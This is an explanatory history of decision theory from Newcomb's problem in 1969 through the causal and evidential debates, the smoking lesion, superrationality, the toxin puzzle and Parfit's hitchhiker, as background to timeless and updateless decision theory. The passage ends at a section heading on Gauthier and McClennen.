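# A history of timeless and updateless decision theory, 1969 to 2012

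## What is Newcomb's problem, and how did it reach print in 1969?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are accounts of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed TDT. Wei Dai, who had earlier started a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist, proposed UDT. Most of the work appeared on the group blog LessWrong from 2009 onwards. Both theories say that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or somebody predicts it, not just its own immediate act. A TDT agent uses probabilities updated on what it has observed, while a UDT agent uses the ones it held before observing anything. This advice is easier to understand alongside the puzzle behind it, Newcomb's problem, which a physicist devised around 1960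 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Two boxes and two arguments

Two boxes stand in front of you. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). Some time ago, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, yours included, predicted what you would do. If it expected you to take only the second box, it put the million there. If it expected you to take both, or to decide by tossing a coin, it left the second box empty. The contents are now fixed, and you know all of this. In the restatement that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick suggested picturing the being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology, or as God if the reader preferred.

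The payoffs are these:

| | Second box full | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In each column, the upper figure is $1,000 larger. One act *dominates* another when it has the better result in every possible state of the world, and the dominance principle is the rule that one should choose the dominant act. Under this rule, one should take both boxes. A 2002 Slate essay on Nozick illustrates the point by giving the boxes glass backs and seating your wife on the far side of the table, where she can see what is in them. Whatever she sees, she wants you to take both.

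The case for one box rests on *expected utility*: the average of an act's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. (Dollars can stand in for utility here.) Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), a theory most philosophers knew at the time, uses the probability of each state *given* the act. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act you choose. Then:

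- taking only the second box is worth p × 1,000,000;
- taking both is worth p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000, which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each act is worth $500,500. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses 90% accuracy in its example, and at that level one box is worth $900,000 and two boxes $101,000. At 99%, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The predictor therefore doesn't need supernatural powers, because being more than 0.05 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss is enough to favor one box.

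The two arguments differ only on whether your own act should change the probability you assign to the million being in the box. Suppose this probability is q whatever you do, because the contents are already fixed. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so expected utility by itself does not favour taking one box.

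The phrase "the predictor is right 90% of the time" is also ambiguous. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that the chance of your taking one box, given that the being predicted it, differs from the chance that the being predicted it, given that you take one box. The calculation needs the second number. Slate's essay illustrates the difference with a poll of *Scientific American* readers. Roughly 70% of those who picked a side chose one box, so a being that always predicted one-boxing would be right about 70% of the time. It would also fill the second box for everybody, so two-boxers would get $1,001,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000, and even Jeffrey's formula would favour taking both. The one-box argument therefore requires a predictor that can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

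### From Livermore to the Hempel volume

William Newcomb was a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a 2026 French chapter, he came up with the puzzle in 1960 while thinking about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem in game theory. In it, two prisoners held apart must each decide whether to cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by testifying. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both testify.

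The family resemblance is close. Schmidtz and Wright write out a Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's own sums: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. One player's payoffs then match the table above exactly, with the partner's choice in the place of the prediction. If the partner thinks very much as you do, your cooperating is strong evidence that the partner cooperates too, and the one-box argument returns as an argument for cooperation. (Schmidtz and Wright stop short of calling the two problems equivalent.)

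In his 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", Nozick wrote that he first heard the problem in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal, a professor in Princeton's department of astrophysical sciences, and that he discussed it that year with Newcomb, Kruskal and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. Later accounts of how the puzzle reached him vary, and in Slate's essay a mathematician called "David Kruskal" passes it on at a cocktail party. In 1963 Nozick was finishing his doctorate at Princeton, and Newcomb's example already posed a problem for the rule of choice that he proposed, with reservations, in his dissertation. He introduced the puzzle in the paper as someone else's work, writing, "It is a beautiful problem. I wish it were mine." The paper came out in a volume of essays in honour of the philosopher Carl Hempel. The volume carries a 1969 copyright, though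 Nozick and Gardner, writing in 1974, gave the date as 1970.

### What Nozick argued

By 1969, an obvious way to reconcile the two principles was to use dominance only when the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act, and to use Jeffrey's formula otherwise. Dominance reasoning can go wrong when the probabilities do depend on the act. Schmidtz and Wright reproduce a table of Nozick's in which one act yields 10 in the first state and 4 in the second, while its rival yields 8 and 3. The first act dominates. But suppose that choosing it makes the second state 90% likely, and that choosing its rival makes the first state 90% likely. The dominant act then has an expected value of 4.6, and the rival 7.5. Under this rule, one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the probabilities there depend on the act.

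Nozick stated this position and then rejected it, mainly because of parallel cases. In the one that Gardner's readers saw, a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in middle age of a painful hereditary disease, and any child of his will die of it too. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, though not enormously so. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball on the ground that choosing scholarship would make it likely that S was his father. The choice is evidence about who his father was, but it cannot change that fact.

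Nozick gave two further cases, one about a vaccine and one in which two brothers face a Prisoner's Dilemma and probably share a gene that inclines its bearer towards the dominant act. From all of his cases he drew a different test, based on whether the act *influences* the state. If it does, the agent should weigh the outcomes by their conditional probabilities; otherwise the agent should follow dominance, however strong the correlation between act and state. By this test, both Jeffrey's rule and the unrestricted dominance principle of the statistician Leonard Savage were too broad. Philosophers later built causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, on Nozick's distinction, and Jeffrey's approach became known as evidential decision theory.

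To apply the test to Newcomb's problem, Nozick had to specify how the predictor works. He thought that if it sees the future, or if causes can run backwards in time, there is no puzzle and one should take one box. He stipulated instead that the predictor examines you beforehand and bases its prediction on the state you are in. That state helps to explain both the prediction and your later choice, but your choice does not help to explain the prediction. Under those conditions, Nozick favored taking both boxes.

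Nozick did so without much confidence. He expected to leave one-boxers unconvinced and suspected that a proper solution lay deeper than he had gone, so he ended by asking them what separates Newcomb's case from those of the brothers and the vaccine, where dominance seems so clearly right. In the paper's notes, he admitted that the father case is flawed, because merely *preferring* the academic life should already be evidence of the gene, and the final choice then adds little. He also admitted that the vaccine case had briefly tempted him towards the non-dominant act. He tried to explain why Newcomb's problem feels different from the others. The being fills the box because of a belief *about your act*, so the explanation of what the box contains mentions your act, and this can produce a feeling of influence where none exists. He added in a note that the box's contents and your act share a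 source in your earlier state, and that a fuller inquiry would have to pursue this. TDT later did something similar, with a computation as the shared source.

Slate's essay recounts that in the 1990s Nozick came to think both arguments deserve some weight, because almost everyone switches when the sums change. Resolute two-boxers leave the first box when it holds only $1, and most one-boxers take it when it holds $900,000. The one-boxers' switch owes less to doubt about their argument than it may seem. With $900,000 in the first box, Jeffrey's formula recommends taking one box only if the predictor is more than 95% reliable, so a one-boxer who is unsure of the predictor can switch and still be following the formula.

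### The letters to *Scientific American*

Martin Gardner brought the problem to a mass readership in his "Mathematical Games" column in July 1973. Citing that column, Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* reports that Newcomb himself favoured taking one box. Gardner then forwarded more than 650 pages of readers' mail to Nozick and printed Nozick's response in March 1974. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, 5 proposed some form of cheating, and 4 held that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction. Nozick's friends and students had divided almost evenly. Gardner's readers had chosen to write in, so their margin is weak evidence of what people in general think, and it is no evidence of who is right.

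The most common complaint against two-boxing was that the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick answered that this misses the two-boxer's position. A consistent two-boxer expects to find the second box empty and leave with $1,000, but still thinks taking both was the better choice, because one-boxing would have left him with nothing. The economist William Bamberger was one of the few two-boxers who tried to explain where one-boxers go wrong. He wrote that they compare the average winnings of two groups of people when they should compare the options open to one person. Isaac Asimov also wanted to take both boxes, as an act of defiance in defense of free will.

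Newcomb also proposed a variant aimed at those who escape the puzzle by allowing backward causation. The predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the second box, and you get the million only if the number is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if it expects you to take one box. The objection is that your choice could not make a number prime. Nozick replied on behalf of his opponents that it doesn't have to, because on their view the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime.

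Several readers said their choice depended on when the being made its forecast. If it did so before they had ever heard of the problem, they would take both boxes. If it was still watching while they thought the matter over, they would try to settle on one box, though some hoped to switch to both at the last minute, which Nozick thought underestimated the predictor. These readers were reaching for the idea of *precommitment*, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you will later have reason to avoid, for instance by signing a contract with a heavy penalty. A commitment made before the forecast helps cause the forecast. Even a strict follower of Nozick's test should therefore make it, if a reliable predictor will notice, because it brings $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. That reason is gone once the boxes are closed, so the same person can sensibly pay to become a one-boxer before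 the forecast and, having failed to arrange it, take both boxes afterward.

Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, disagreed. He wrote that the situation is equivalent to one in which the human "moves first and openly". Nozick objected that Heppe needed to explain why, if the two situations are really the same, one seems so much less clear than the other. Nozick's demand was fair, and much of the later work on timeless and updateless decision theory can be read as an attempt to meet it.

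Heppe's move also suggests a distinction between choosing an act and choosing a *policy*, a complete rule that assigns an act to every observation you might make. With closed boxes there is only one possible observation, so choosing a policy hardly differs from choosing an act. If the second box is made of glass, you might see it full or empty, which gives four possible policies. Schmidtz and Wright would take only the second box while it is opaque and they cannot rule out some influence on its contents. They would take both as soon as they could see inside, since average winnings no longer matter to someone who is looking at the money. That is hard to fault as a choice of act, but it may do badly as a policy, because a predictor that fills the glass box only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind will seldom show them a million.

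## Why did philosophers split into causal and evidential camps?

Nozick had proposed a test for deciding which of two principles of choice to use. During the 1970s, several philosophers replaced this test with a single rule of expected utility that rivaled Jeffrey's. This turned the dispute over Newcomb's problem into one about how to define expected utility.

The two rules differ on which probability should weight each outcome. Write A for an act, S for a state of the world, and u(A & S) for the utility of doing A when S holds. Then:

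- evidential decision theory (EDT) maximizes V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S);
- causal decision theory (CDT) maximizes U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S).

P(S | A) is Jeffrey's probability of the state given the act. P(A > S) is the probability that "A > S" is true, where "A > S" means "if I were to do A, S would obtain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the second formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. The two probabilities differ in cases like that of Nozick's would-be scholar, whose choice is a sign of who his father was but cannot affect it.

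In Newcomb's problem, EDT's formula gives the one-boxer's calculation. For CDT, the prediction is already in the past, so "if I were to take one box, the being would have predicted one box" and "if I were to take both, the being would have predicted one box" have the same probability, q, which is the probability that the being predicted one box. CDT's formula therefore gives the two-boxer's calculation, in which taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

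This result doesn't depend on how one draws the table. Suppose the columns are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. But if you were to take both boxes, the prediction would be right only if the being had predicted two-boxing, which has probability 1 − q. Taking both is therefore worth (1 − q) × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000, which is again $1,000 more than the q × $1,000,000 for taking one.

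### Several versions of one causal theory

Gibbard and Harper brought Stalnaker's idea into print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which they had circulated in January 1976. They started from the ordinary thought that someone weighing a major decision asks what would happen if he performed each act. They distinguished two kinds of expected utility, V and U, and said that V measures an act's value as news, while U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

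One of their examples concerns King Solomon, who wants another man's wife. He has learned that uncharismatic kings tend both to act unjustly and to lose their thrones in revolts, and that their bearing, fixed since childhood, causes the revolts. Sending for the woman would be evidence that he lacks charisma, but it would not cause a revolt. EDT can advise him to abstain, while CDT tells him to send for her if that is what he wants (the example leaves morality aside). Later writers called cases like this "Solomon's problem".

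The argument over Newcomb's problem depends heavily on how one reads "if I were to". A one-boxer can say, in ordinary English, "If I took one box, the being would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." Philosophers call this a *backtracking* conditional, because it reasons from the act back to its earlier causes. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives an everyday example: if a man obsessed with his eight hours of sleep had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper defends one-boxing but grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the reading they need, which excludes backtracking. The dispute is therefore about which conditional a rational agent should consult, and analysing the word "would" cannot settle it.

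The formula also had a technical weakness. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates it with a bet that costs $100 to enter and pays $1 if you win a coin toss. You are bound to lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Each gets probability zero, so the bet scores zero and the formula would permit you to take it.

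Brian Skyrms in 1980 and Lewis in 1981 avoided the difficulty by moving causation into the description of the states. In Lewis's version, a *dependency hypothesis* K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent maximizes

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K).

P(K) is the probability of hypothesis K, not conditional on the act. Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, "the million is there whatever I do" and "it is absent whatever I do", and taking both boxes yields more under each. Skyrms distrusted conditionals as ambiguous, so he used a full specification of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence for each K.

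James Joyce's 1999 version loosened the assumptions further. To evaluate an act, it shifts the probability of each possible world in which you don't perform the act to the nearest worlds in which you do. Joyce also proved a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The theorem covers EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probability in it. Jeffrey's theory had come with a theorem of this kind from the start, so Joyce's result removed that advantage, but it doesn't establish which theory is right.

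Gallow shows that the causal formulas agree whenever it is determinate what each act would lead to. Lewis had made a similar point in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988), where he wrote that causal theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. He also wrote that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", though he added that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about Newcomb's problem.

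### The other prisoner as a predictor

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) answered the objection that Newcomb's problem is science fiction by reducing it to three conditions. First, an agent may take a thousand dollars or leave it. Second, nothing the agent does now affects whether they get a million. Third, they get the million if and only if some process that could be used to predict their choice gives the result it would give for a person who leaves the thousand. The process may run before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to treat it as a prediction.

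Lewis wrote that the best way to predict someone's choice is by simulation, which means putting a replica of that person in a replica of their predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, but the easiest one to find is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. Each prisoner then gets a million if and only if the other leaves their thousand, which makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem.

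The other prisoner needn't be much like me for causal and evidential decision theory to disagree. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The theories disagree whenever the average estimated reliability of the predictive process exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money. The average combines how likely the process is to be right if I take the thousand and how likely it is to be right if I don't.

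Lewis thought that equating the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem should help the causal side, and he would take the thousand in both, however alike the two prisoners were. But the equivalence also lets one-boxers use a realistic example, cooperating with a near-perfect replica. Timeless and updateless decision theory later recommended cooperating with the replica, contrary to Lewis.

### The smoking lesion

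A medical case did more damage to EDT. Later authors trace it to a passage in Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* (1980), which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* reproduces. Skyrms imagined that hardening of the arteries comes from a lesion in the artery wall, not from cholesterol, and that the lesion also makes people eat more cholesterol. The extra cholesterol would even slow the lesion's growth. Skyrms said that a rational man who believed this should accept an offer of Eggs Benedict, and that he would be a fool to diet to try to ensure he had never developed the lesion.

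Skyrms then recalled a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher that smoking and lung cancer might be correlated because one genetic cause produces both. The evidence had gone against Fisher, but if he had been right, and smoking were pleasant and otherwise harmless, it would be foolish to give it up to make the gene less likely. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) already listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known examples, alongside Newcomb's problem. The usual modern version combines the lesion from Skyrms's example with the smoking from Fisher's.

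Causal and evidential decision theory give different answers in the following invented example. Out of 100 people, 30 have a lesion that always causes cancer, and nobody else gets cancer. Smoking has no effect on who gets cancer. Of the 40 smokers, 24 have the lesion, as do 6 of the 60 non-smokers. Smoking increases a person's utility by 10 units, and cancer reduces it by 100.

| | Chance of lesion used by EDT | EDT value | Chance of lesion used by CDT | CDT value |
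|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 24/40 = 0.6 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 0.3 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Abstain | 6/60 = 0.1 | −10 | 0.3 | −30 |

EDT advises against smoking. CDT recommends it, and would do so whatever the chance of having the lesion, because that chance is the same in both rows. Most people who accept the story's premises side with CDT here, including many who would take one box. They then owe an explanation of the difference, because abstainers in this example do better on average than smokers, just as one-boxers do better than two-boxers. (TDT's explanation is that the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and the lesion does not.)

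### How evidentialists defended themselves

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT, properly applied, would lead people to smoke. His argument became known as the tickle defense. In a rational agent, the lesion can cause smoking only through beliefs and desires, which the agent can notice, perhaps as a craving or "tickle". Noticing the craving already gives the agent evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. In probabilistic terms, the craving *screens off* the act from the lesion.

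Suppose that 50 of the same 100 people feel a craving, including all 30 with the lesion. Four-fifths of those with the craving smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody without the craving smokes. That gives 40 smokers, 24 of them with the lesion, as before. Of the 10 people who feel the craving but abstain, 6 have the lesion. Among people with the craving, the chance of having the lesion is therefore 0.6 whether they smoke or abstain. For them, EDT values smoking at −50 and abstaining at −60, so it recommends smoking, as CDT does.

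Eells also applied the argument to Newcomb's problem. He held that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, so an agent who knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. On this defense, the evidential formula remains intact and EDT recommends taking both boxes, contrary to the evidentialist's best-known conclusion that the agent should take only one.

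It also assumed considerable self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also guide people who don't know their own minds that well. Paul Horwich, himself a one-boxer, pointed out that you may know your beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce your choice, so the choice can still give you information. Eells replied in 1984 with a version in which the agent keeps learning during deliberation. Howard Sobel argued that even this version does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and that when EDT does give the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason.

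Jeffrey tried another repair in 1983. He called a decision *ratifiable* if the act still looks best on the assumption that you have finally decided on it. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because once you have decided to take one box, you should expect the million to be there, and taking both would then bring $1,000 more. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because once you have decided on it, you should expect the opaque box to be empty, and switching to one box would lose you $1,000. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does not make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and Joyce argued that the only good reason for requiring it is a causal one.

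In the *Preface to this edition* (2016) for a reissue of Eells's book, a participant in these debates recalled that Jeffrey, EDT's founder, thought CDT gave the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Others, such as Horwich and Terry Horgan, accepted EDT's conclusion that one should take only one box.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The chief argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, put this as a taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. He replied that by the time two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had similarly concluded that if somebody is good at predicting behavior and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well.

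Lewis then argued that one-boxers need not accept that moral as common ground. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people he expects to act irrationally *by EDT's standard*. Such a predictor cannot exist if the agent knows the predictor's policy. Suppose one-boxing is irrational by that standard. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, and because the agent knows this, one-boxing has the higher evidential value, which contradicts the supposition. The same contradiction follows if two-boxing is the irrational act. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so the acts do not tie.

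An evidentialist can therefore deny that irrationality can be rewarded, except by surprise, so a known policy of rewarding it would be impossible. "So it's a standoff," Lewis wrote. This was a generous conclusion for a committed two-boxer. It means that his reply defends CDT against the taunt but gives one-boxers no reason to change their minds.

When the box is glass, the taunt applies to EDT too. Once you can see the contents, your act tells you nothing about them, so EDT agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes, and evidentialists will also seldom find a million there. *Riches and Rationality* gives the evidentialist's answer in a dialogue. The evidentialist argues that two people who see different things in their boxes have different evidence and face different choices, so comparing their winnings proves nothing. In the original problem, the one-boxer and the two-boxer face the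 same choice. The other speaker protests that she was unlucky and might have left with $1,001,000. The evidentialist's restriction is reasonable, but it means "who ends up richer?" is no longer a neutral test, because one first has to decide which people faced the same choice.

One-boxers concede that they forgo a thousand dollars that they could have had on top of whatever the other box held. Causal theorists concede that one-boxers end up richer. They can also accept that it is rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction, though irrational to take only one box after it. Theories of plans and dispositions tried to remove this conflict between the rational disposition and the rational act.

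### Trouble for the causal theory

CDT's supporters knew early on that the theory had its own difficulty. Gibbard and Harper described a man in Damascus who has an appointment with Death at midnight. The man can stay or go to Aleppo. Death is an excellent predictor and will be waiting in whichever city he expects the man to be. Once the man decides on one city, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other. He therefore has no stable choice under CDT, though it is hard to say what he should choose.

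Egan, himself a convert to CDT, described cases in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) where the right choice seems clear and CDT recommends a different one. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, assigns numbers to the best known case. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to be rid of them, unless you are one yourself, and you are almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing is worth −90 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you aren't, and not pressing is worth 0. If p is your present probability of being a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 10 − 100p and recommends it whenever p is below 0.1, even though, if you press, you should conclude that you have just killed yourself.

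EDT gets this case right, since it assigns pressing a value of about −90. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because neither act is ratifiable. Once you decide not to press, you should be confident that you are sane, and so wish to press. Wedgwood, who thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, concluded that neither CDT nor EDT was adequate and proposed a new theory. Egan also had a general method for turning counterexamples to EDT into counterexamples to CDT, and the LessWrong post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* took it up.

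Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT: a philosopher who still accepts CDT after considering Newcomb's problem should not give it up because of these cases. Joyce (2012) considered a version in which you are aiming a gun at a despot and may have a lesion that makes people shoot and miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and holding fire is worth 0, so CDT favors shooting while the chance of the lesion is below 0.25. But your growing inclination to shoot is itself evidence of the lesion, and Joyce held that a causal theorist must take account of it before acting. When the chance reaches 0.25, the two acts have equal expected value and the inclination stops growing. This answers the objection that CDT tells you to shoot while ignoring what you know about yourself, but it doesn't give the verdict Egan's readers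 wanted, that shooting is simply wrong.

Philosophers have not settled on an answer to the original problem either. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 21% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, about 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one.

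## Who had already proposed choosing a whole plan instead of a single act?

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act, but both evaluate acts one at a time, using the probabilities the agent has at the moment of choice. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls this "straightforward maximization". From 1983 onwards, various writers, many of whom were not working on Newcomb's problem, proposed evaluating lines of reasoning, dispositions, plans or programs instead of single acts.

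### Hofstadter's twenty letters

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted his June 1983 *Scientific American* column about a Prisoner's Dilemma he had played by post with twenty friends. Each friend telephoned him to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told them not to consult anyone and to make as much money as they could for themselves, without caring who came first.

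Hofstadter hoped the players would argue that if reasoning alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either all rational players choose C or all choose D. Each player gets $57 if all choose C and $19 if all choose D, so each should choose C. Hofstadter thought this held even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on your desk. If the envelopes held answers to the division problem and you corrected your own answer from 49 to 39, you would then expect to find 39 in the others, even though their contents had not changed.

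Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they reason like this, count on the others to do so, count on the others to count on it, and so on. A superrational player works out one answer for everyone who reasons the same way. Hofstadter thought "choice" was the wrong word for this, since nobody chooses what 507 divided by 13 is. A LessWrong writer later called his contrast between choosing and reasoning "really the core insight of the TDT idea" in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*.

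Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors earned $43 each and cooperators $15. Martin Gardner defected with regret and said the dilemma was like Newcomb's paradox. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation does when the game repeats, defected without regret. Even the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

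The argument concerns people who all reason the matter through and rely on each other to do so. The vote suggests that Hofstadter's friends were not such people, so it doesn't refute the argument. Let r be the chance that another player picks the same letter as you, whichever you pick. By the evidential formula, C is worth 3r per opponent and D is worth r + 5(1 − r), so C comes out ahead only when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. (The threshold in Newcomb's problem was 50.05%.) Among the twenty friends, both rates were below this. Each cooperator matched 5 of the 19 others (26%), and each defector matched 13 (68%).

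Hal Finney, a programmer whose exchanges with Wei Dai are part of the early history of updateless decision theory, was not persuaded. In *Superrationality*, a post to the extropy-chat mailing list, Finney (2006) gave three reasons. First, hardly anyone who hears the argument believes it. Second, economists reject it because accepting it would mean giving up the rule that rational players discard dominated strategies. Third, symmetry only requires both players to do the same thing, which they also do when both defect. Finney put the least weight on the third reason, but it is the only one that addresses the argument itself. It assumes that dominance has already ruled out cooperation, and Hofstadter would deny that dominance reasoning applies when the same line of thought produces both players' choices.

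Hofstadter's column also described a game in which twenty people may each send a telegram claiming a billion dollars. A claimant gets the money only if nobody else claims it, so nobody wins if all send or all abstain. The superrational solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen face. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives, and each player wins nearly 2% of the time. A player who rolls any other face has no chance of winning unless they send a telegram anyway, but Hofstadter argued that a person who ignores the die never decided to follow it. He was therefore recommending a *policy* in the sense introduced earlier, a rule that covers every result of the roll, and telling players to stick to it after seeing the result.

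Finney recalled that he had once done this. Hofstadter closed the column with a real lottery for a million dollars divided by the number of entries, with no limit on entries per person. Finney guessed that about 100,000 people would take part, made up a five-digit number, and put his finger on a page of random digits with his eyes closed. The numbers didn't match, so he stayed out. Other readers submitted enormous numbers of entries.

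### The toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) had presented a related case that January. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract forbids hypnotists, hitmen and anything else that would give you a separate reason to drink.

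In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would accept the illness for the money, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink and therefore don't intend to. Kavka concluded that an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act itself. A reward for having the intention is not such a reason, so we can't intend something just because we would be paid to intend it, just as we can't believe something just because we would be paid to believe it. Kavka's agent also remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier winners drank the toxin, but learns that there were no earlier winners.

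Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a similar difficulty with promises. In his example, your car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver would take you home for a large reward, which you can't pay until you get there. You can't lie convincingly, and you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying would be worse for you, so you know you wouldn't pay. If you promise to pay, the driver can tell that you are lying and leaves you there. Parfit considered the reply that you could decide to keep your promise, but argued that you can't decide to do something you know you won't do.

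If you had been trustworthy, you would have got home, but Parfit did not think this made it rational to pay. He argued that under the theory that each person should pursue their own interest, it is rational to become trustworthy if you can, but still irrational to pay. He defended such advice with a case he named after the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open the safe, and will probably kill you all if you do. You take a drag that makes you temporarily insane, so threats stop working on you. Taking the drug is rational, but the crazy things you do under its influence are not. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", and it became the standard objection to arguing that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

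In Parfit's version of the hitchhiker case, the driver can see the hitchhiker's beliefs, while in other writers' versions the driver can see his intentions or dispositions. Greene points out that the driver cares about these only as clues to whether the hitchhiker will pay, so the driver only needs to predict that reliably. If the hitchhiker believes he will pay but the driver expects him to change his mind, he stays in the desert. If the ride is worth $1,000,000 and the reward costs $1,000, the hitchhiker faces Newcomb's problem with the second box open, because once he is home he can see that he has been lucky. Evidential decision theory therefore fails here too, as it does when the box is glass.

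Greene also thinks such cases are common, and gives an example in which one person plays both roles. You can't face your usual four laps of the park, so you promise yourself that you will stop at three today. If you foresee that after three laps a fourth will seem like a good idea, the promise no longer motivates you to start, and you don't run at all.

Yudkowsky discussed the hitchhiker problem in a 2009 LessWrong post, "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve". In his version, which Academian and Heighn quote in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, you are about to die of thirst, you and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces.

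### Gauthier's dispositions and McClennen's resolutions

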